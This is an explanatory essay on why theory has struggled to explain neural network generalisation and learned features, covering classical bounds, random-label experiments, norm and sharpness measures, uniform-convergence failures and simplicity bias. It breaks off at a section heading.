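# Why progress on explaining neural network generalisation and learned concepts has been slower than hoped

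## What are the two questions, and what progress was hoped for?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers start with random values and run a training procedure that adjusts them a little at a time until the function gives the right outputs for a set of examples. Two questions about these networks have been open for decades. Why does a network that fits its training examples also do well on new ones? And what concepts does it form in doing so? In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about finding answers, but they call present understanding "primitive" and note that theory plays little part in the daily work of building networks.

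### A network and its training

CIFAR-10 is a public collection of colour photographs in ten classes, including ships, dogs and trucks. It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 held back for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so to a computer it is a list of 3,072 numbers. *What can Deep Learning learn from Liner Regression?* (Vodrahalli, 2017) contains notes on a lecture in which the Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht discussed a network for classifying these images. The network had 145,578 parameters, nearly three for every training image.

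Such a classifier takes in the 3,072 numbers and returns ten scores, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The calculation runs through a series of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a parameter (a "weight"), adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. For a given photograph, the pattern of activations across a layer is the network's representation of that photograph.

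Training requires a measure of error, the loss, which is large when the scores favour the wrong classes. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If θ is the list of parameters, L the loss and η the step size, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). Backpropagation computes the gradient ∇L, working from the last layer back to the first. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses a small random batch of images, which takes far less computation than using all 50,000.

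A researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient in this procedure, as Simon and colleagues point out, and can write down the equation for every step. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* contrasts this with the physical sciences, where equations model a material object. A network is already mathematics and code, so there is no gap between model and object. The huge number of interacting parameters and the irregularity of real data still limit prediction.

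### Why does it do well on new images?

Training error is the share of training images that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share of held-back images that it gets wrong. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. A network generalises when it does well on examples not used in training. Modern networks routinely reach zero training error. This is not impressive by itself, because a lookup table of the 50,000 images would do the same and be useless on a new photograph.

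Large neural networks turned out to be surprisingly good with new data, although statisticians had good reason to expect something close to a lookup table. A polynomial with 21 coefficients can pass through every one of 21 noisy measurements of a smooth wave, but it may swing wildly between them. This is overfitting. A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training examples. Theorists long assumed, as Communications of the ACM reported in 2018, that such a network would encode its training data and fail on anything else.

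*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the size of the puzzle by counting the ways a network could label the test images after getting every training image right. With ten classes and 10,000 test images, there are 10 to the power 10,000 possible labellings. Only one is entirely correct, and the overwhelming majority are very inaccurate. The paper's experiments used a case small enough to study in detail, functions that take seven binary digits and return a single one. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ different functions agree with all 64 training examples, and a learner that picked among them at random would do no better on the test inputs than guessing. Trained networks did much better than that when the function to be learned was simple, but poorly when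 it was very complex.

Something must therefore steer training towards a tiny minority of the functions that fit. Whatever makes a learner prefer one such function over another is called inductive bias. Mingard and colleagues separate the problem of explaining this bias from the one most practitioners work on, which is how to make a network that already generalises a few points more accurate. For example, training with small batches instead of large ones can improve accuracy by up to 5%. That gain is commercially important, but fully explaining it would not explain why the network generalised in the first place.

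### What has it learned to detect?

Suppose the classifier correctly labels a new photograph "ship". Somewhere between the pixels and the scores, its activations must carry information that separates ships from trucks, which might concern the outline of a hull, a mast, or the blue of the water. A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes internally, though researchers have not agreed on an exact definition. They tend to use "concept" for a feature that people can name. Features arise during training without anyone specifying them, and no labels show which of the 145,578 parameters detect which features.

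The two questions are linked, because the features a network learns determine which new cases it gets right. A ship classifier that relies on hulls and one that relies on water may both score well on the held-back photographs, since most ships are photographed at sea. Only the first is likely to recognise a ship in dry dock, and this difference would not have shown up in the test error. Stefano Soatto of the University of California, Los Angeles, described the ideal case to Communications of the ACM. He said that the possible images of a friend are practically infinite, but that the information identifying the friend in all of them should be much smaller than a single image. A network that had found this information would recognise the friend in any clothing or lighting. Real networks can depend on much stranger features. The same article describes work at Kyushu University in Japan, where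 changing one pixel could be enough to make a network classify a taxi as a dog.

### From the perceptron to Breiman's list

The theory of neural networks dates back to the mathematical neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943 and the perceptron, a simple learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. Theorists first asked about expressivity, meaning which functions such a device can represent and whether it can learn them. Some early hopes did not depend on theory. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) reproduces a recollection in which Marvin Minsky confessed to the "naive idea" that a big enough network "might get lucky" and become able to envision things. Minsky gave up on networks after the 1950s because he lacked a few million neurons. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of how little single-layer perceptrons could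 compute, and interest in the field declined.

It revived in the 1980s, when backpropagation made it practical to train networks with intermediate layers. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams (1986) described an experiment relevant to both questions. They trained a small network on 100 of the 104 facts about who was related to whom in two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. The network had to represent each person using the activity of six neurons. When the researchers inspected these neurons, they found that one mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. No one had supplied these categories. The neurons formed a distributed representation, in which several neurons jointly encode each item and each neuron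 helps encode many items. The network also answered correctly on the four facts left out of training, which the researchers explained by saying that its internal features matched the structure of the problem. For a network this small, a few sentences could satisfactorily explain what it had learned and why it generalised.

Some researchers doubted that the approach would extend to harder problems. In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat analysed neural networks statistically in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. The dilemma is that a model that is too simple misses the pattern, while one that is too flexible follows the noise in its particular training sample. They judged the feedforward networks of the day largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception, whatever hardware ran them. They suggested that the fundamental challenges were "about representation rather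 than learning per se".

Three years later the statistician Leo Breiman wrote down what remained unexplained. The occasion was a short essay, *Reflections after Refereeing Papers for NIPS*, about the main annual conference on neural networks (now NeurIPS). Breiman complained of "conflicting stories" on four points, which Mingard and colleagues reprint:

1. "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?"
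2. How many parameters does such a network in effect use? If a network with 145,578 parameters behaves as though it had far fewer, its failure to overfit is less surprising, but someone has to say how to count them.
3. Why does backpropagation not end up in a poor local minimum? At such a point every small change to the parameters makes the loss worse, even though much better settings exist elsewhere.
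4. When should one stop training? According to what *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, a conference paper of 1995, calls folklore, error on new examples falls early in training, reaches a minimum and then rises again while training error continues to fall.

Breiman complained in the essay that the conference already had too much mathematics. *To theory or not to theory* (2008), a blog post that collects some of the essay's sharper lines, quotes his wish for "far fewer theorems" and more scientific inquiry and engineering. Twenty-eight years after Breiman, Mingard and colleagues considered the four questions still "surprisingly relevant".

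### The alchemy dispute

By the mid-2010s deep networks (those with many layers) were better than every rival method at recognising images, but the theory had not kept up. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* (2015) observed that older methods such as linear regression came with strong statistical guarantees, while deep learning generally came with none. The author knew of no proof that a network trained by SGD from a bad starting point would necessarily improve. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks could also fit randomly assigned labels. Communications of the ACM's *Technical Perspective* says that Breiman's first question "has come to animate the theory of deep learning".

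The discomfort became public in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting an award at NIPS for earlier work with Recht, said that machine learning "has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). According to *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (Hutson, 2018), his complaint was that researchers did not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and had no rigorous criteria for choosing one network design over another. François Chollet, also at Google, agreed and spoke of a reliance on "folklore and magic spells".

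Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that working devices have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the criticism was dangerous, because the field had once before dropped neural networks for lacking guarantees. Although the networks worked, researchers had spent over ten years favouring methods they could prove things about. LeCun compared this to searching for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there.

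Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their tone suggests. LeCun accepted that better understanding was needed and told Rahimi to work on it. Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that by rigour they chiefly meant better experiments, like the controlled ones physicists use to take apart a complex system. Rahimi was not asking for a return to provable methods. They complained that "empiricism" had come to mean beating benchmarks, or trying things until something worked. They also withdrew one of the talk's examples of unstable training, which had turned out to be a software bug, but stood by two others in which changing only the order of additions led gradient descent to very different solutions. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi added that the problem was one of teaching, because a newcomer sees only magic without simple experiments and simple theorems. Breiman had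 asked for much the same thing in 1995.

### What people hoped for, and by when

LeCun's examples imply that a theory of deep learning would come eventually, but they don't indicate when. Most of the hopes on record likewise describe what researchers expected to achieve without giving a date, so checking them means comparing those expectations with what exists now.

Around 2015 and 2016, theorists placed their hopes in generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on the generalisation gap. It typically grows with the complexity of the set of functions the learner might produce and shrinks as the number of training examples rises. By the usual measures of complexity, large networks were far too flexible for the limit to be useful, so theorists looked for a measure that would capture the sense in which trained networks are simple. Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and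 Nathan Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, built one from the overall size of the weights. Moritz Hardt, Recht and Yoram Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, instead proved that if SGD takes few enough and small enough steps, removing a single training example barely changes the result. Theorists were cautiously optimistic that such work would lead to bounds tight enough to apply to real networks.

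Some theorists believed they were close to an explanation. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (Poggio, Liao and colleagues, 2018) opened by saying that a satisfactory theory of deep learning was finally emerging, and included generalisation among the questions it covered. Tomaso Poggio, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Communications of the ACM* that such a theory would be of practical use, because understanding how networks work means understanding how they fail, and so how to improve them.

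Hopes for the study of learned concepts developed separately. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed that researchers examine individual neurons and weights much as biologists examine cells. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative: networks consist of features that researchers can study and understand, the connections between features form "circuits" that researchers can also understand, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. If the claims held, they could be the foundation of a new field. The group, then at OpenAI, reported its surprise at "how approachable the network is on this scale", but said it had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model.

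Five years later, the ambition was much larger and had a target year. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published on 24 April 2025, Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" and described the aim as something like a "highly precise and accurate MRI" that would fully reveal a model's inner workings (quoted in Reece, 2025). VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* reports that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* also cites a longer estimate from Amodei, of five to ten years until anyone can reliably understand the internals of models, which would mean some time between 2030 and 2035. The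 2027 target is less demanding because a tool might detect most problems in a model without explaining how the model works.

Most recently, researchers have again put their hopes in mathematics. Simon and colleagues expect a theory, modelled on physics, that would predict broad statistics of how a network trains and performs, but not the fine detail. They call it learning mechanics, and would judge it by whether it greatly reduces the trial and error in choosing training settings such as the step size η, helps people design datasets by predicting their effects, and gives work on AI safety a rigorous foundation. They foresee major progress on ten open problems "in the coming years", but set no date for the theory as a whole.

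## Why do classical bounds on test error fail for neural networks?

Around 2015, theorists placed their hopes in generalisation bounds based on a method that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971. The method starts from the training error, which is easy to measure, and adds an allowance for the chance that a classifier fitted its training examples by luck. For the networks that engineers use, this allowance is far above 100%. Later attempts to shrink it produced bounds that could increase with more training data, even as the actual test error fell.

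### How a bound works

If someone chooses a single classifier before seeing any data, its error on 50,000 random images will differ a little from its true error, just as the share of heads in 50,000 coin tosses differs a little from a half. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the difference is at most √(ln 40 / (2n)) with 95% probability, where n is the number of images. For n = 50,000, this is 0.6 percentage points.

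The same reasoning does not cover a trained network, because training selected it for doing well on these same images. If a learner searches through enough candidates, one of them will fit by luck. The classical remedy, uniform convergence, is to prove that training error and true error are close for every function in a set simultaneously, so that the guarantee holds for whichever one training picks. For a set of N functions, the limit becomes √(ln(40N) / 2n), so a million candidates raise it only from 0.6 to 1.3 points.

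The weights of a network can vary continuously, so N is infinite, and theorists replace the count with a measure of the set's capacity. One such measure is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of examples that the functions in the set can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three, because they can divide three points in all eight ways, provided the points do not lie in a row, but cannot divide any four points in all sixteen. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit on the generalisation gap is √(C/n), where C is the VC dimension.

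This works well for simple models. A linear classifier with p inputs has a VC dimension of about p, as *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) points out. Having many more training examples than inputs is then enough to explain why the classifier generalises.

Researchers have tested a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. It has 1,649,402 parameters. A network's VC dimension generally rises with its number of parameters, so that number can serve as a rough stand-in for C. With 50,000 training images, √(1,649,402 / 50,000) is about 5.7, which limits the gap to 574%. This bound is vacuous because no classifier can be wrong more than 100% of the time. The real gap for this network is about 14 points. The formula would require about 165 million training images to bring the limit down to 10%.

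Rademacher complexity is a finer measure, because it takes account of the images themselves. Give each training image x₁, …, xₙ a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function h in the set that matches these labels best. The complexity is the average quality of that match over many rounds of tossing:

R = average over σ of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

If the functions cannot fit random labels at all, R is close to 0 and the bound is tight, but if they can fit any labels, R is 1 and the bound is vacuous. There was some hope that the bound would be useful for neural networks, since real photographs might be too regular for networks to fit arbitrary labels to them.

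### Networks that fit random labels

Nobody can calculate R exactly for a large network, but its definition suggests an experiment. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label with a random one, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They then trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. Because the random labels had no connection with the images, nothing the networks learned from them could help classify new images.

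The experiments used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. Random guessing is 10% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% accurate on ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Labels | Regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | Data augmentation, weight decay | 100% | 89.05% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | None | 100% | 85.75% |
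| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | None | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | True | None | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | None | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | Data augmentation, weight decay, dropout | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | None | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | None | 95.20% | 0.11% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | Weight decay, dropout | 91.18% | 0.09% |

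The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They also fitted images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the proportion randomised. The networks were evidently learning the remaining pattern and memorising the random labels.

Regularisation is any addition to training meant to favour simpler models. Weight decay pulls all the weights towards zero, dropout switches off random neurons during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images, such as crops. These methods helped, especially on ImageNet, where removing all three lowered test accuracy by 18 points, to 59.80%. That is still far better than guessing, so most of the generalisation did not depend on them. The methods also did not reliably prevent memorisation. Among the networks, only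 the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels once weight decay was on.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one intermediate layer needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels to any n examples, where d is the number of values in each example. For CIFAR-10 this is 103,072 weights, fewer than the 145,578 in the network from Recht's lecture.

In a 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the researchers explain how to use the experiment as a test of theories. The small Inception has a gap of 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. A quantity that takes the same value in both cases cannot explain the difference. This rules out several explanations:

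- **The capacity of the architecture.** The VC dimension and Rademacher complexity of everything the network can represent do not depend on which labels it receives. The experiment also suggests that R is close to its maximum of 1.
- **Uniform stability.** The stability that Hardt, Recht and Singer proved for SGD is a property of the algorithm and ignores the labels. Hardt and Recht, who were also among the researchers on the random-label experiment, accepted that it was too weak to separate the two cases.
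- **Explicit regularisation.** Networks generalise without it and can memorise with it.
- **Ease of training.** Gradient descent fits random labels nearly as easily as true ones, so the reason why training succeeds must differ from the reason why networks generalise.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why classical bounds can't be fixed by arguing that SGD reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture can represent, at least in the basic form of that argument. If the set of functions that training can reach were simple, the gap between training and test error would be small for any labels. But on random labels, training error is close to zero while test error is unavoidably high. The functions that training reaches with *true* labels might still be simple, but a bound can use this only if it depends on the data or on the particular weights that training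 found.

### Bounds that depend on the trained weights

Theorists took this route over the next few years. Two of the best-known results, from groups led by Peter Bartlett and Behnam Neyshabur, combine three measurements of a trained network. The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. The distance from initialisation is how far training moved the weights from their random starting values. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds have this form:

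test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + B · d√h · (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_d) · Δ / (γ√n)

Here B is the greatest length of an input, d the number of layers, h the number of neurons per layer, s₁ to s_d the spectral norms of the layers, and Δ the distance from initialisation relative to those norms. The user can choose any threshold γ. The product of the spectral norms limits how much a small change in the input can alter the scores. If the margins are large compared with that product, the network's decisions are insensitive to small changes, and the network is simple in a way that parameter counts don't measure. One might expect memorising random labels to need larger weights, which would correctly give a larger bound.

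The random-label paper had already shown that a smaller norm does not always mean a lower test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear method to MNIST, a public set of handwritten digits, and found the solution whose weights had the smallest norm. Preprocessing the images halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found a more serious problem: the bounds grew with the size of the training set, even as test error fell. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST training sets of different sizes, stopping each time when 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as n^−0.43. The distance from initialisation rose at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms rose in proportion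 to n. These quantities grew faster than the √n in the bounds' denominator, so the bounds rose as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, test error fell to about 37% of its earlier value, while the bounds became nearly five times larger.

For the same network, an older bound based on the parameter count is of order dh/√n. With all 60,000 training digits, this is about 21, or 2,100%, which is useless as a guarantee, but the bound does fall as data is added. The newer bounds replaced the parameter count with quantities that seemed harmless but depended on the amount of data.

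The result depends partly on the training method. Nagarajan and Kolter used SGD with one example per step, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. But the choice of γ does not explain the result. In a smaller experiment described in a blog post on the paper, Kolter's research group, Locus Lab, set γ to the median margin, which makes the bound as lenient as is reasonable. The bounds still increased, though more slowly and perhaps levelling off. They also kept growing when the group enlarged MNIST up to 16 times with artificial digits.

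### An example where uniform convergence must fail

A better norm might conceivably fix the problem. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore asked whether any bound based on uniform convergence could work, and constructed an example in which none does. The example needs only a linear classifier, and the version here uses rounder numbers than theirs.

Suppose a training set has n = 100 examples, each with a label y of +1 or −1. Each example has one signal coordinate, equal to 0.0707 × y, and D = 1,000,000 noise coordinates. The noise is random and unrelated to the label, with variance 1/D in each coordinate, so the noise vector has length about 1. The weights all start at zero, and one gradient step adds each example, multiplied by its label, to the weights.

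The signals all point the same way, so they add up. The signal weight becomes 100 × 0.0707 = 7.07, and on any example it contributes 7.07 × 0.0707 = 0.5 towards the correct answer. The noise weights become the sum of the 100 training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. What they contribute depends on the example:

- **A training example.** Its own noise vector is part of the sum, and the product of that vector with itself is about 1. The margin is about 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.
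- **A new example.** Its noise is almost perpendicular to each of the 100 stored vectors. Each product is about 0.001 in size with a random sign, and 100 of them add up to about 0.01. The margin is 0.5 ± 0.01.
- **A training example with its noise reversed.** The stored vector now counts against the correct answer, and the margin is about 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

The classifier gets every training example right and will practically never misclassify a new one, since that would take a fluctuation of 50 standard deviations. But it misclassifies every example in S′, which is its training set S with all the noise reversed.

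S′ is exactly as probable a training set as S, because the noise is as likely to point one way as the other. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction of training sets, say 5%, but it must exclude the same sets for all classifiers. At most 10% of sets are then either excluded or have an excluded mirror image, so at least 90% remain together with their mirror images. For any such pair, the classifier trained on S has a true error of about 0% but an error of 100% on S′. The bound has to cover this difference, so it cannot be smaller than about 100%.

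Restricting the set of functions does not help, because Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem applies even when the set contains only the classifiers that training produces, all of which have almost no test error. Setting the noise weights to zero would give a classifier with very few parameters and a good bound, but in this example that bound cannot be extended to the original classifier. The same difficulty may affect compression and PAC-Bayes methods, which have given useful bounds for modified networks.

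Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a real network with 100,000 neurons in its intermediate layer. They trained it to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. Test error fell steadily with more data. They then moved each training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were 60,000 of them. Around each training point, the boundary between the classes bulged far enough to include the nearby part of the other sphere. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities near the training data. These irregularities rarely affect new points, but bounds based on uniform convergence must include their effect. The spheres are an artificial task, and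 how far the conjecture holds for photographs or text remains open.

There are ways around the theorem. In the linear example, the classifier does better on new data than on S′, and someone worried about overfitting only needs a limit on how far test error can exceed training error. A one-sided bound of this kind would work in all the examples, as Locus Lab acknowledges. But the existing techniques limit the difference in both directions, because that is much easier to prove. Even PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state in one-sided form, come from a two-sided result. According to *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), uniform convergence might also still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, but that would not explain why networks generalise without it.

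There is a theorem that a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that this does not rule out neural networks generalising without uniform convergence, because learnability requires success on every possible distribution of data, while the puzzle of deep learning concerns one algorithm on one distribution. Stability bounds are another option because they consider only the function that training picked. However, the strong version ignores the labels, and Zhang and colleagues note that the weakest version is equivalent to bounding the gap between training and test error directly and has so far been hard to use.

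### Do any of the measures track the gap?

A vacuous bound could still contain a useful idea. If networks with a smaller spectral norm regularly had a smaller gap between training and test error, the norm would be a clue to why they generalise, whatever the constants in the formula. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures for this kind of relationship. They chose three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, width, batch size and step size, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. With repetitions and a second dataset of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They trained all of them to nearly the same loss, so that differences in training error would not predict the gap.

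Each measure's score was its Kendall rank correlation with the generalisation gap, which is 1 if the measure puts the networks in the same order as their gaps, −1 if it reverses the order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.400 |
| Path norm | 0.373 |
| Variation between gradients at the end of training | 0.311 |
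| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 |

The spectral-norm bound ranked about 77% of pairs of networks in the wrong order. Parameter count and VC dimension also correlated with generalisation in the wrong direction, because deeper and wider networks tended to generalise better.

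The positive scores can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure based only on a network's depth, with guesses where depth didn't help, would score 0.362, almost as high as the path norm (the sum of the products of weights along every route from input to output). They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results. The depth-only measure dropped to 0.11 and the path norm to 0.311, while relative sharpness rose slightly to 0.516. This method removes some misleading correlations, though Jiang and colleagues call it only a "small step" towards finding causes. The networks were also small by the standards of the time, and all classified images.

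Sharpness, the most successful measure, describes how quickly the training loss rises as the weights move away from their values at the end of training. The loss rises slowly around a flat minimum and quickly around a sharp one. The idea that flat minima generalise better dates from the 1990s and became popular again in 2016, when Keskar and colleagues observed that training with large batches led to sharper minima and higher test error. Intuitively, a network at a flat minimum does not depend on finely tuned weights, so it should encode less about the chance details of its training set.

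Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that the sharpness of a minimum depends on how the weights are scaled. Suppose a neuron that replaces negative sums with zero has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. Changing these to 0.01 and 100 leaves the network's function the same, so it makes the same errors. But adding 0.01 to the incoming weight now doubles the neuron's contribution, whereas before it changed it by 1%. Rescaling can therefore make the minimum look as sharp as one likes without affecting generalisation, so raw sharpness cannot determine the gap.

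Measuring each change relative to the size of the weight removes this problem, since a 1% change in the incoming weight has the same effect in both versions. That may be one reason relative sharpness did best in the comparison. But Zhang and colleagues showed that in linear models, the loss has the same curvature at every set of weights that fits the data exactly, whether those weights generalise well or badly.

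Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because a good average can hide complete failures. They argued that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its weakest prediction. They tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of networks, each pair differing in one setting, and looked for the worst case. Every measure had at least one comparison in which it predicted the wrong direction of change whatever the random starting weights.

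This standard is strict, but some measures did well in most of the comparisons. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data, although some norm-based bounds again rose with more data in small networks. Nearly all failed to predict the effect of changing depth. There was little to predict for changes in width, because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after differences that could be noise were discarded.

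Dziugaite and colleagues also show why a norm can appear in a valid bound without explaining generalisation. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doubles the norm but leaves every decision unchanged. If the norm after training correlates with test error, it does so because both depend on the data and the training method.

### Small changes in training, large changes in the measures

If a measure reflects the cause of generalisation, it should stay roughly constant when generalisation does. Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, tested this on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with a dataset of clothing pictures. They concentrated on the path norm, a strong candidate because the kind of rescaling that Dinh and colleagues described does not affect it.

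With SGD and a step size of 0.01, the path norm was around 100,000 for small training sets and fell as the sets grew. Switching to Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step for each weight, lowered it to around 0.1, and it no longer changed consistently as data was added. Reducing Adam's step size to 0.001 raised it above 100,000 again. Test error hardly differed between the three setups. The path norm also continued to change after the network had fitted every training example, falling with SGD and rising with Adam.

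Zhang and Louis also proved that, for networks that automatically rescale their internal signals, two different training schedules can produce the same function at every step even though the weights grow enormously under one of them. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights then grows too, while test error stays the same. The rescaling objection therefore applies to ordinary training runs as well as to artificial edits.

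Zhang and Louis accept that these measures should respond to the training method when the method changes which function the network learns. They object to measures that shift by orders of magnitude when performance does not. They also acknowledge that methods which deliberately seek flat minima typically improve accuracy, so the geometry of the minimum is useful in practice even if no measure of it yet explains the gap.

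One PAC-Bayes measure was much less sensitive to the training method but still failed to track test error across datasets. It gave nearly identical values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although the errors on these datasets are very different. More generally, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no bound can be uniformly tight for overparameterised models.

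In Zhang and Louis's experiments, a different kind of measure ranked the three datasets correctly and followed the fall in error as training sets grew. It depends on how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training examples, and does not use the trained weights.

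## Does a preference for simple functions explain generalisation?

Classical bounds depend on all the functions a network could represent. The alternative is to accept that a network can represent almost any function and ask which ones it tends to produce. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this approach removes most of the mystery. He thinks that we should expect flexible models with a preference for simple functions to generalise, that decades-old theory proves this, and that much simpler models show the behaviour that seemed peculiar to neural networks.

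### Flexible models with a soft preference

The usual way to avoid overfitting is to forbid complicated functions, for example by allowing only straight lines and parabolas. Wilson recommends allowing them at a price, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His main example is a polynomial w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … of very high order. The fitting procedure minimises

error on the training data + Σ γʲ wⱼ²

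where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 costs 2 on x, 1,024 on x¹⁰ and about a million on x²⁰. Points that lie on a straight line therefore produce a straight line. Higher powers come in only when the data require them.

With a polynomial of order 150, this method described both simple and complicated curves reasonably well and could also pass through every point of pure noise. Wilson also found that a penalised polynomial of order 15 always did at least as well as unpenalised ones of orders 2 and 15, in tests on three problems with training sets of different sizes.

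Theorists use the term benign overfitting for a model that can fit noise perfectly yet predicts well when the data have a pattern. Neural networks show this when they can memorise random labels but still classify real photographs. The linear classifier in Nagarajan and Kolter's example did too, because it stored its training noise across a million coordinates, where the noise barely affected its predictions. Wilson reproduced the experiment in which some CIFAR-10 labels are randomised, using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assigns probabilities to whole functions before seeing any data. The Gaussian process made no training errors, and its test accuracy fell gradually as the share of wrong labels rose, much as it does for neural networks.

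Double descent is a related puzzle. As a model gains parameters, its test error often falls, rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. Statistics textbooks describe only the first fall and the rise. A 2019 paper by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made the pattern famous, though Wilson traces it to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989.

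Even linear regression can produce this effect. Suppose there are 100 training examples, and each input is the correct answer plus independent noise. If each example has 100 inputs, only one set of weights fits all the examples. These weights are typically large, because they have to cancel the noise in those particular examples, and they predict poorly on new examples. If each example has 10,000 inputs, infinitely many sets of weights fit, and the standard method picks the smallest weights. The result is close to a plain average of the inputs, and averaging 10,000 noisy copies of the answer removes nearly all the noise. More parameters help here because small weights happen to suit the problem.

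In these examples, the preference clearly comes from a penalty that someone chose or a rule for breaking ties. Networks generalise without any such penalty. Wilson's argument therefore also needs evidence that trained networks are simple, and that their simplicity is enough to guarantee a low test error.

### A bound that counts bits

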